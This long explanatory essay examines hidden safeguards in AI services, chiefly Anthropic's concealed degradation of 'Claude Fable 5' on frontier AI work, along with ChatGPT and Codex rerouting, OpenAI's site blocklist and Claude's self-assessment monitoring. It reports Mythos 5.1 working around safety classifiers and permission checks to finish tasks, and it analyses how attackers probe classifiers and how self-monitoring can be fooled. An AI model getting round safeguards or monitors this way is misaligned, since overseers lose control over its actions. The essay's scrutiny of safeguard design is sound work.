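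Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme try again after seven days. In June, yurukusa wrote that the programme often rejected individual developers automatically. Anthropic's October rules explicitly admit individuals to Defense Access, so that complaint may be out of date. But even a two-day decision is far too slow to help when an agent stops overnight.

A simpler remedy is not to charge for blocked requests. Anthropic already waives the charge for cybersecurity blocks that come before any output. It still charges for biology blocks at that stage, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so researchers whose harmless requests are blocked pay too.

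When a conversation switches to Opus, Anthropic charges for the new answer but gives a credit because Opus has to process the stored conversation again. In the login example, waiving the charge for the blocked request saves the developer $1.50. If she has to start a new session, she still pays about $19 to repeat the earlier steps, and Anthropic's billing rules don't mention a refund for that cost. yurukusa advises users to save the ID of every blocked request and ask for that money back on the grounds that a product defect caused the expense.

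## What happened when Anthropic hid a safeguard in Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that made the model less useful for building advanced AI models and gave the user no sign of it. By late Wednesday, the company had apologised and announced a visible replacement.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's launch announcement listed three subjects that Fable 5's classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

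A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. It applied to "frontier LLM development", or building the most advanced language models. Anthropic gave three examples: software that prepares and supplies data for a model's first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training over many chips, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Willison believed that Anthropic had never announced a silent intervention of this kind before.

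The system card named three methods. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why half the chips in her training run are idle.

- **Prompt modification** changes the text the model receives. The service could add an instruction to give only general advice, for example, while the engineer still sees her own question on the screen.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's activations as it writes. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a tendency, such as giving vague answers. Researchers often find one by running the model on texts with and without the tendency and subtracting one set of average activations from the other. The service then adds the vector to the activations: h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activations, v is the vector and α sets the strength.
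- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and leaves the original ones alone. In a common version, the new weights are W′ = W + BA, where W is a large table of original weights, and B and A are two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. B and A could hold about 65,000 between them, or 0.4% as many. A company could train them to make the model worse at one kind of work and apply them only to flagged requests.

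Anthropic gave these as examples and did not specify which it used at launch. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original passage, in which the company said it expected little change in the model's behaviour apart from lower effectiveness at frontier development.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have encountered the safeguard often. If they accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their traffic (0.03% ÷ 0.1%). If they each sent ten times the average, it would have affected at least 3%.

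### What news reports confused

The hidden safeguard degraded Fable 5's own answers rather than falling back to another model, but several news reports confused it with the visible safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also describes a switch to a less capable model. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, although Anthropic had announced a visible fallback for distillation from the start.

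An engineer who falls back to Opus 4.8 gets a model that she could have chosen herself and that has published test scores. Anthropic published no scores for the degraded version of Fable 5, which makes the harm harder to judge.

Engadget's account also wrongly suggests that researchers discovered the behaviour by using the model. Researchers and the public know about this safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless calls the omission from the launch announcement "quite misleading". That criticism is fair because, although the promise to inform users covered only the three subjects listed, a reader had no reason to suspect a fourth.

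### Why Anthropic restricted AI development

Anthropic said in the system card that the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up AI development as a whole. It worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally strong safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. In the original passage, Anthropic also cited recent models' ability to accelerate their own development.

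Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not doubled the company's pace of progress. This finding is compatible with the restriction, though thezvi sees a tension between them. A model can save a rival's engineers a lot of time without doubling the rival's pace of progress. But Anthropic's explanation of the safeguard included no estimate of how much faster a rival would move with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8, so outsiders could not judge how much the restriction would achieve.

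Anthropic also pointed to its terms of service, which already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A technical restriction works even on people who ignore the terms. However, the terms don't explain why Anthropic chose these particular tasks, because the safeguard targeted a much narrower range of work than they cover. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the consumer terms are broad enough to cover almost any machine-learning work, perhaps even a student's first image classifier.

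After the criticism began, a spokesperson told Fortune that national security was a further reason. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wanted to protect the lead that the US and its allies hold in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and so did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips, for example. Anthropic had not mentioned this reason in the original passage, but it fits with chip design being one of the examples there. It also makes the limits of the terms of service more relevant, since a foreign state has little reason to fear breaking a contract or losing an account.

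Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public earlier that month, and the safeguard would have made its best model less useful to competitors. thezvi concedes that the motives may have been mixed but thinks it is legitimate for a company to stop rivals from using its product to compete with it.

None of these reasons explains why Anthropic hid the safeguard. The company gave its reason for that only when it reversed the decision.

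### How people reacted

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that objections began within hours of the release. They came from researchers who had long criticised Anthropic's closed approach, but also from AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. Some objected mainly to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself.

Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, called the policy "appalling" and set out his argument in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, because it told users when they fired. But he called a model that became less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", meaning that it no longer served its user. He asked why Anthropic had not also built a classifier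 that visibly downgraded AI research requests, and the company announced one the next day.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage". He argued that it gave much more credibility to people who say AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. This criticism of the policy's effect on public trust holds even if Anthropic's concern about safety was sincere.

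Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed the opposite, that the leading company should not use its top model for frontier research but everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would then, he argued, stop advancing by definition. That doesn't follow, because another company could use the model to overtake the leader. His point about the imbalance is stronger, and making the safeguard visible did not address it.

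Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined the model telling an Alzheimer's researcher that it was "becoming a bit dumb" on the AI part of the work. He thought concentrating these capabilities in one company would slow science and harm humanity overall. Most medical AI projects don't involve building a frontier language model, so they should have fallen outside the safeguard's stated scope. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer couldn't check whether the classifier had stayed within that scope.

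The same uncertainty affected people who study AI safety. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the friends the writer asked in the field could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, which made them very hesitant to use Fable 5. Their projects included interpretability research, which studies how models work internally and involves much of the same code as model development. Understanding AI reports a related worry that an academic benchmarking Fable 5 on AI-development tasks might have published the degraded model's score as the real one.

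Few people defended the decision to hide the safeguard. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, praised the model's performance and did not focus on the restrictions. The LessWrong writer looked for the best case for Anthropic but had not seen any employee publicly defend the policy in the first 24 hours.

thezvi came closest to a defence. He argued that Anthropic had chosen the version that would interfere with the fewest answers, and that the alternative for most people was Opus 4.8, not an unrestricted Fable 5. Yet he still called the decision a serious mistake. Far more people would worry about secret interference than would experience it, so in his view, visibly downgrading ten times as many requests would have been less disruptive. He offered this as a judgement, without survey data, but the hesitation among safety researchers is consistent with it.

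### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after launch. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) credits Maxwell Zeff of Wired with breaking the story. The company told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

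In a longer statement from ClaudeDevs, its account for developers, Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so Anthropic has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

Anthropic also warned in the statement that the visible version would be easier to get around, so it expected to block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers. It asked users to report mistakes through the feedback command in Claude Code, the thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form for the API. Users could not have reported the hidden safeguard's mistakes because they had no way to recognise them.

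One reader of the LessWrong post soon reported that they had asked Fable 5 to check and correct some mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and the conversation moved to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that they would not have noticed the change if they hadn't been notified. One anecdote isn't enough to tell how often this happened, but correcting a paper's mathematics seems very different from building a frontier model.

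On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card and recorded in a changelog, alongside spelling and formatting corrections, that it had replaced the safeguard. The revised passage describes a classifier that triggers fallback. It no longer includes the promise that the safeguard would be invisible, the three methods or the estimate of 0.03%. Readers who want the original wording have to find an older copy or rely on people who quoted it.

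Anthropic also removed a footnote about how the original safeguard affected the model's alignment. The footnote was in a part of the card that assesses whether a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. The hidden safeguard would, by design, have had a similar effect on some of those companies. An engineer at one of them who received a subtly worse training system could not have told whether the cause was Anthropic's policy, a misaligned model or an ordinary mistake.

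The reversal satisfied some critics more than others. thezvi considered the matter mostly settled and praised Anthropic for reversing course without first defending the policy in public. He reports that Ball also thought the company had quickly done the right thing. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.

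### How the safeguard affected the model

Anthropic also examined whether the hidden safeguard might harm the model. This question is part of "model welfare", the study of whether AI systems have experiences or interests that deserve moral concern. Because nobody knows whether they do, Anthropic reports "apparent" distress, which it measures from what the model writes and with probes.

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, and the model appeared distressed. Anthropic compares this to "answer thrashing", which it had seen in an earlier model. In answer thrashing, a model works out one answer but writes a different one, notices and tries again, repeatedly. The version of the safeguard that Anthropic launched did not make the model appear more distressed than it did without the safeguard.

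Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic reports that it resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement to the original, although it still expressed some concerns. The replacement did not increase apparent distress.

These findings come from Anthropic's own tests, and the company's short account does not give the measurements or say what the concerns were. The stated preference is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its reports against evidence from its internal states.

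The prototypes' failures matter to users whether or not models can suffer. Anthropic meant the safeguard to make the model less effective at one kind of work, but in early tests the prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning. In an agent, such a disruption could spoil many later steps. The launched version didn't cause the same increase in apparent distress, but that doesn't show how much worse it made the model's answers.

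### What remains unknown

Anthropic has not reported how many people the hidden safeguard affected. Its figure of 0.03% was a forecast, and converting it into a number of users would require traffic figures for those days. The hidden version was probably active for about two days, though the exact duration is unclear. Anthropic announced on June 10 that visible fallback would begin "this week", and by June 11 the system card described the original safeguard as replaced.

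The strength of the degradation is also unknown. In the engineer's case, a weak version might have left out one useful optimisation, while a strong one might have led her to spend a week investigating the wrong fault. Anthropic could have measured the difference by running the same AI-development tasks with the safeguard on and off, but it has not published results from any such test.

It is also unclear how often the safeguard affected the wrong people. Anthropic expected "very few false positives" but gave no rate. If its estimate that the safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic was right, wrongly flagged requests can't have exceeded that share, but they could still have been most of the flagged requests. For example, if genuine frontier development made up only 0.01% of traffic, at least two-thirds of the flags would have been wrong. Many people on social media insisted that the safeguard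 must have affected more traffic than Anthropic estimated, but this is very hard to establish from outside because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one.

Anthropic could probably answer some of these questions. It keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so when it apologised it should still have had the conversations from launch day. Its public statement did not offer to tell organisations which of their answers it had weakened. An engineer who used Fable 5 on June 9 to design a training system therefore had no way to know whether she should redo the work.

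### What later models do

Users had little time to try the replacement before unrelated export controls took Fable 5 offline from June 12 to July 1. Since then, Anthropic has kept the restriction on AI development but tells users when it applies. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic lists "a narrow set" of tasks that trigger a visible fallback. The examples still include chip design and systems for training across many chips. Anthropic has added kernels (small programs that run directly on a chip) for certain non-standard chips, which fits its national security argument. It no longer lists software for the first stage of training, though such work may still trigger the fallback.

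The false positives Anthropic warned of in June may have been temporary. By September, it counted frontier development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. But that only compares it with Anthropic's other classifiers, and the cybersecurity classifier's rate is easy to beat. Without a published rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether the visible safeguard is now as precise as the hidden one was supposed to be.

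The restriction now also applies to a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, which has similar classifiers. When they flag a request, the model falls back to Opus 5, which has no restriction on frontier development. Anthropic promises that all fallbacks on these models are "transparent", as they are on Fable 5. An engineer whose request is flagged can therefore still get help and know which model provided it.

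It is less clear whether the restriction on frontier development applies to Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes visible routing for cybersecurity and biology but does not mention frontier development. It also promotes the model for machine-learning research. Anthropic may have dropped the restriction or left it off the page. Its launch announcement for Fable 5 also omitted frontier development, while the hidden safeguard was active.

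## Where else have AI services intervened without saying so?

Nine months before Anthropic released Fable 5, OpenAI was switching models in ChatGPT without telling the user. It later did much the same in Codex, and it has kept its browsing agents away from some websites without telling the sites' owners.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a router that chooses which model answers each message. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router switches models when a conversation turns to "sensitive or emotional topics", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*. The reply then comes from a stricter model, which could be GPT-5 or a variant that users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety".

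Suppose a woman is discussing the plot of her novel with GPT-4o, an older model, and mentions that her father died last spring. The stricter model might answer that message before GPT-4o answers the next. She would see one reply in a different tone, with no explanation.

OpenAI had disclosed a narrower version of the router in advance. Its blog post that month described the router as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", so readers would not have expected a passing personal remark to trigger a switch. A technical review by a user called Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the router, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Users also found signs of a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for messages that might be asking for something illegal.

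ChatGPT revealed the switch only if the user asked about it, which is weak disclosure because the user has to suspect something first. Lex's findings also suggest that a question about the model can trigger the router, so a user who asks which model is answering might cause a switch by asking.

The details came out because one user documented the switch and others got similar results. Many users were already suspicious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that its invisible model picker was sending their questions to cheaper, less capable models. Users can't tell from the outside whether a switch is meant to protect a distressed person or to save money.

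OpenAI had good reason to want a stricter model for some conversations. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model so agreeable that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. But that was not a reason to hide the switch from users. After the switching drew attention, Turley explained how the router worked, but The Decoder doesn't mention any promise to notify users.

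### Codex requests sent to an older model

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI used classifiers to detect signs of an attack and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field.

OpenAI's launch material was vague about the use of a different model. The announcement, as Fortune (2026) quotes it, lists safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access and enforcement. In its post on trusted access, OpenAI warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". Neither passage mentions a different model.

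A week after the launch, a Pro subscriber worked out what was happening. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, the user describes working with Codex from the morning until it suddenly became much slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model in a response. The software had been receiving this information all along, but few people open those logs.

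This user noticed because they were at the keyboard and knew how the newer model normally behaved. Someone who had left an agent running overnight would have found only the finished work, perhaps worse than usual.

Most users probably received no notice at first. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a plan to add notifications to all Codex products "to make users aware that they are being rerouted". In an early, undated version of its Codex safety page, OpenAI wrote that the latest alpha (early test) version of the command-line tool showed a message and that other products would follow "in the next few days". By April 30, both the command-line tool and the app had a notice, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*.

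API customers were due to get a much clearer signal. According to a policy quoted in the same forum thread, OpenAI could temporarily revoke their access if suspicious traffic passed a threshold, and their requests would then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI still uses that code. An error is more disruptive than a fallback, but customers won't mistake it for poor performance by the model they chose.

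After repeated flags, OpenAI could also reroute all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2, including those unrelated to security, until the user verified their identity or OpenAI lifted the restriction. A later commenter in the Hacker News thread reported that the rerouting had come back even though they were verified.

Vaughan suggests sending Codex a trivial command and reading the model's name in the response. This should reveal a restriction on the whole account, but it would miss a switch that applies only to flagged requests, because a trivial command is unlikely to trigger one. In the login session, the harness would have to record the model's name at every step to show that the session had switched to GPT-5.2 at the port scan.

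The number of people OpenAI wrongly rerouted is unknown. Vaughan refers to dozens of reports on the public issue tracker and cites four, one from February and three from April. The reported tasks include routine work on a user interface, an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a video-downloading tool that used the developer's own cookies. Reports from the first weeks are an especially poor guide to the total because many users didn't know there was anything to report, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

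OpenAI has since made the choice more explicit. For some GPT-5.6 models, it describes a message telling users that a request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. The user can wait or retry with a faster model that may be less capable. If the developer is at her desk, she can decide whether the faster model is good enough for the login fault.

### A website that agents could not open

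The person most affected by an intervention may not be using the AI service, as when a tool blocks someone's website. In October 2026, Search Engine Journal described a central check that OpenAI's browsing tools make before they open a website. The check, called Aura in OpenAI's code, covers ChatGPT's live search and Browser Use, a Codex feature that lets the agent operate a browser. If Aura lists a site as blocked, the tool refuses to open it and stores that verdict for 24 hours. Neither the user nor a company's administrator can override the verdict with a rule that allows the site.

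The article centres on an unnamed international media publisher. Its writer advises the publisher and so has an interest in the dispute, but the tests are detailed enough to be persuasive. Since May 2026, ChatGPT had repeatedly failed to load the publisher's pages, showing only general error messages. The publisher's server logs contained no visits from ChatGPT. If the publisher's own firewall had blocked the agent, the logs should have recorded the rejected request.

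Codex gave a more specific message, that "the site-safety policy blocks this action", and told the agent not to look for another way in. Two competitors' sites loaded normally in the same session, as did a page that used the publisher's technology under another company's domain name. Weeks later, all five addresses tested on the publisher's own site were still blocked. This pattern strongly suggests that the domain name itself had been flagged. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged in writing that a safety block was active.

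The article's comparison of training crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for future models, is weaker evidence. OpenAI's crawlers made only about 5,000 successful connections to the site in 30 days, while Anthropic's made 564,000. But the article also says that OpenAI's crawlers operate separately from the site-safety check, so the block would not explain the difference.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how sites get on the list. OpenAI could use a classifier, buy a list from another company or have a person decide. Because the tools send details of the chat along with the web address, some researchers suspect that certain conversations can get a whole site blocked. This is speculation, and the tests on the publisher's site provide no evidence for or against it.

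OpenAI's help pages do mention a global blocklist, and they explain that agents may be unable to visit some sites for security, safety and compliance reasons. But the owner of a blocked site receives no message and has no public way to look up the reason or to appeal. The owner is also unlikely to notice the block, because the site's logs don't record visits that were stopped before reaching it.

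The publisher ran a 24-hour advertising campaign with OpenAI partly to get another way to reach its support staff. The staff passed the case to specialist teams "to review the block and determine whether it's expected". The review was still going on when the article appeared.

Users can lose something too, even though Codex announces the block. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare how ten newspapers covered a strike, and one of the papers is on the list. The agent receives the error and writes its comparison from the other nine. Unless the agent mentions the missing newspaper, the researcher is no better informed than the Codex subscriber whose logs named GPT-5.2.

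### Monitoring without intervening

Anthropic's self-assessment system is also invisible to the user, but it does not interrupt the session. It has run since June 2026, and the company described it in October. After Claude answers, a hidden instruction prompts it to review the whole conversation, including that answer. It then writes a short assessment, which can include the type of harm, its priority, the reason for the flag and whether Claude refused the request. Anthropic uses these assessments for later review, as Business Today reports, and relies on other safeguards to block harmful requests.

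The system runs on a large part of Claude's traffic and is available on every model since Fable 5. It needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. The Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that each check uses about ten extra tokens and that the system adds less than 2% to computing costs.

Anthropic found that self-assessment on Fable 5 caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

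The first two figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude any harm that both systems missed. If the other classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations, for example, the 78% figure would mean that self-assessment caught about 70% of them (0.90 × 0.78), plus any that the other classifier missed and it caught. Anthropic also tested the system on kinds of fraud and cyberattack that it had left out of the training examples, and Claude still detected 90% of them.

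Having a model grade its own conversations has an obvious weakness, because someone who has persuaded Claude to help with an attack may also have persuaded it that the work is harmless. Auto mode leaves out the agent's prose for a similar reason, but self-assessment covers the full exchange. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss misuse, especially when users try to evade it.

A false-positive rate of 1% would be troublesome in a classifier that blocks. Self-assessment doesn't interrupt anyone, but Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation, so users lose some privacy when it makes a mistake. The developer with the login fault might not want a stranger to read her server's configuration, but she can still rely on the repair. She would have reason to doubt the repair after a silent fallback or the degradation that Anthropic hid in Fable 5.

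The same system can monitor at one time and intervene at another. Anthropic describes its real-time classifiers as monitoring "while the main conversation flows naturally", which is accurate until one of them blocks an answer. A useful test for intervention is whether the session would have gone differently with the system switched off. Self-assessment doesn't change the session as long as the hidden instruction and the rating don't remain in the text that Claude reads before its next reply. If they do remain, they could influence that reply, which would make self-assessment an intervention.

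Monitoring can still have serious consequences later. According to Prothom Alo, self-assessment in August identified more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse material or related abuse linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. Few people would argue that Anthropic should have notified the customer first.

The table compares what affected people could learn at the time. The site-safety check has two rows because Codex users and site owners receive different information.

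| Case | What changed | Signal at the time | Degree of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's router, September 2025 | A stricter model answered some messages | None unless the user asked | General disclosure, narrower than the practice |
| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answered flagged requests | Model name in the logs | Signal to software only, for most users |
| Codex rerouting, by April 2026 | The same | Message in the product | Notice |
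| Site-safety check, for Codex users | The agent could not open the site | Error naming the policy | Notice without the reason for the listing |
| Site-safety check, for site owners | Agents stopped reaching the site | None | General disclosure |
| Claude's self-assessment, since June 2026 | Nothing in the session | None | Silent monitoring, not an intervention |

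## Does hiding an intervention make it work better?

Self-assessment doesn't change the session, so Anthropic can hide it without affecting anyone's work. Hiding a fallback or a degradation is harder to justify, because the user's results change without their knowledge. Providers still have a serious reason to consider it, since a hidden safeguard might stop more attackers and disturb fewer harmless users.

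### The case for silence

Every visible block gives an attacker information. If one version of a request fails and another succeeds, the boundary lies somewhere between them, and an attacker who keeps trying can find it. thezvi calls a visible downgrade an "oracle" because it shows everyone what does and doesn't trigger the classifier. An attacker who receives a plausible but weaker answer may not realise there is a boundary.

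Some online communities rely on the same idea when they shadow-ban people, hiding a user's posts from others without telling the user. Platform owners do this when they expect people to evade an open ban, for instance by creating a new account, according to *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023).

In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly". If attackers can't probe a safeguard, it should need less of the safety margin that makes visible classifiers block harmless requests.

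Hiding the intervention may also be easier on people whose requests the classifier flags by mistake. They get a weaker answer and carry on, whereas a stop can end a long session. Mike Loukides, who writes for the technical publisher O'Reilly, asks whether losing all the context of an innocuous project is a reasonable penalty. In its original description of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

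### How much silence slows an attacker

A single visible block shows that the classifier flags a request. Detecting a silent degradation takes more work, and the amount depends on how strong the degradation is. Suppose the full model answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly and the degraded model answers a smaller share, p. To tell the two apart reliably, an attacker needs about n answers from each:

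n ≈ 7.84 × [0.9 × 0.1 + p(1 − p)] / (0.9 − p)²

The number 7.84 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. n is about 200 if the degradation lowers the score to 80%, but only about 7 if it lowers the score to 30%.

Hiding an intervention can therefore slow an attacker a great deal, but only when it weakens the model's answers slightly, which leaves the attacker with most of the model's help. To withhold that help, a provider has to weaken the answers so much that a careful attacker will soon notice.

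A hidden safeguard would probably stay hidden for longer on real work than on test questions, because real work is harder to score. Nobody has an answer key for the design of a training system, and trying out one design can take days. But an attacker can still compare the answers with those from another account, another company's model or an older model. For example, it would look suspicious if Fable 5 clearly beat Opus 4.8 on every subject except one.

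Well-funded attackers can afford such comparisons, and thezvi says the hidden safeguard was mainly aimed at foreign adversaries. Hiding an intervention works best against people with little time or expertise, who are the least likely to build a frontier language model.

Anthropic had also disclosed that the safeguard existed, so any adversary who read the system card knew which answers to distrust. The disclosure itself may have deterred adversaries, since someone who can't trust any answer about chip design has to check them all. But engineers with no harmful intent read the same system card and had the same doubts. Leaving the safeguard out of the system card would have kept it secret for longer, but perhaps not for long, since one Codex subscriber took only a week to discover that OpenAI was rerouting requests.

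Anthropic publishes a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block, so it evidently thinks attackers gain little from knowing the policy. It is more useful to an attacker to know where the classifier makes mistakes, which visible blocks can reveal but the list doesn't.

Visible interventions can also reveal a classifier's mistakes to friendly testers. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July, it launched a programme for security researchers to submit possible ways around its cyber safeguards. Anthropic reports that participants in an earlier public contest to break its classifiers found one jailbreak that worked across many queries. Such testing is much harder if testers can't tell whether a safeguard fired.

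An agent can also react to a block. In its internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task. These and similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. They are a reason to give the agent few details about a block, but the harness can still tell the user about it.

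### Would a hidden safeguard be narrower?

As Loukides points out, no classifier catches every danger without also flagging something harmless, and hiding a classifier doesn't make it better at telling the two apart. Hiding it may let the provider choose a threshold with fewer false positives, because fewer attackers are testing it.

The gain from hiding an intervention is limited by how well the classifier recognises the work it is meant to restrict. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argues that the work Anthropic wanted to restrict looks much the same at any size. A system for the first stage of training consists of software to load data and a plan to divide it among machines, whether the result is a frontier model or a small one for a company's own product. mkotlikov writes that none of this "carries a scale tag a classifier can read". If that is right, a hidden classifier would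 confuse frontier work with small-scale work just as a visible one would. The account behind a request may give some evidence of scale, but a small company can rent many chips and a large lab can use a small account.

Anthropic's claim remains untested in public, because the company has published no false-positive rate for the hidden version or its visible replacement.

Anthropic's experience with other classifiers suggests that a provider can narrow a visible safeguard if it has time. The August update to Fable 5's biology classifier made fallbacks much rarer but left them visible, and Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Much of that improvement was probably easy, because the original classifier blocked almost all biology. But Anthropic's second generation of constitutional classifiers was also harder to break than the first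 and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

Hiding the safeguard seems to have let Anthropic move faster, which fits the company's own explanation. The biology update came about two months after launch. So the explanation supports hiding a safeguard for some weeks while a better one is being prepared, but gives much less support to hiding it permanently.

### Sixty mistakes in a million requests

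Suppose a service receives a million requests and its classifier flags 300 of them, including 60 by mistake. The 300 matches Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, but the 60 is invented.

One of the 60 could be someone like Jonathon Ready, the developer who drew attention to the hidden safeguard. He runs a small travel site and trained his own model to rank its search results. If the fallback were visible, he would see that Opus 4.8 had answered his question. He could then accept the answer, ask another company's model, or report the mistake.

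Under silent degradation, he would just get a bad answer. He writes that he couldn't know whether the model was confused, his problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction had affected the answer. He might spend the afternoon rewriting his prompt or looking for a fault in his own code. He could still press the thumbs-down button, but his complaint would look like any other complaint about a bad answer.

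Hiding the intervention loses the provider only a little useful feedback. If a tenth of the 60 people flagged by mistake reported a visible intervention, the provider would receive six reports, probably mixed with complaints from some of the 240 people it had flagged correctly. It couldn't calculate a false-positive rate from six reports, but it can measure the rate by reviewing flagged requests, whether or not the users know they were flagged. Reviewing all 300 would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

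But reviewers see only what is in the record. Someone reading a piece of training code may not be able to tell whether it came from a travel site or an AI lab. If the reviewers recognised only 40 of the 60 mistakes, they would conclude that 13% of flags were wrong rather than the actual 20%. They might then use the other 20 requests as examples of harmful work when they retrained the classifier, which would reinforce the error. A few reports from affected users could reveal the problem.

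Neither policy helps much with harmful requests that the classifier misses, because a successful attacker has no reason to report them.

Visible blocks also let outsiders check the provider. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test with 120 academic multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

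| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The test was small and covers only one point in time, when Anthropic was presumably still blocking almost all biology on purpose. But it showed that the classifier blocked schoolwork more often than virology. If the service had silently weakened its answers instead, the tester would have received 120 answers, and 15 per subject would have been far too few to detect a modest decline in quality.

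The same table supports Anthropic's worry, since it gives anyone a rough map of the classifier's coverage for the price of 120 questions.

### Is a weaker answer less disruptive?

A silently weakened answer may well disrupt a user less than a stop, but visible fallback also keeps the session going, and it tells the user about the intervention.

The comparison has to account for the extra harmless requests that a visible safeguard may flag. The tenfold increase that thezvi considers would bring the example to 3,000 flags. If 240 of them are still correct, the other 2,760 are mistakes. The figures in this table for the harm per mistake are guesses.

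| Policy | Harmless requests affected | Time lost on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | 60 | 4 hours | 240 hours |
| Visible fallback | 2,760 | 5 minutes | 230 hours |
| Visible stop | 2,760 | 30 minutes | 1,380 hours |

On these numbers, a silent intervention loses far less time than a visible stop and about as much as a visible fallback. If each silent mistake lost only half an hour, the total would fall to 30 hours, and a silent intervention would clearly be the best of the three.

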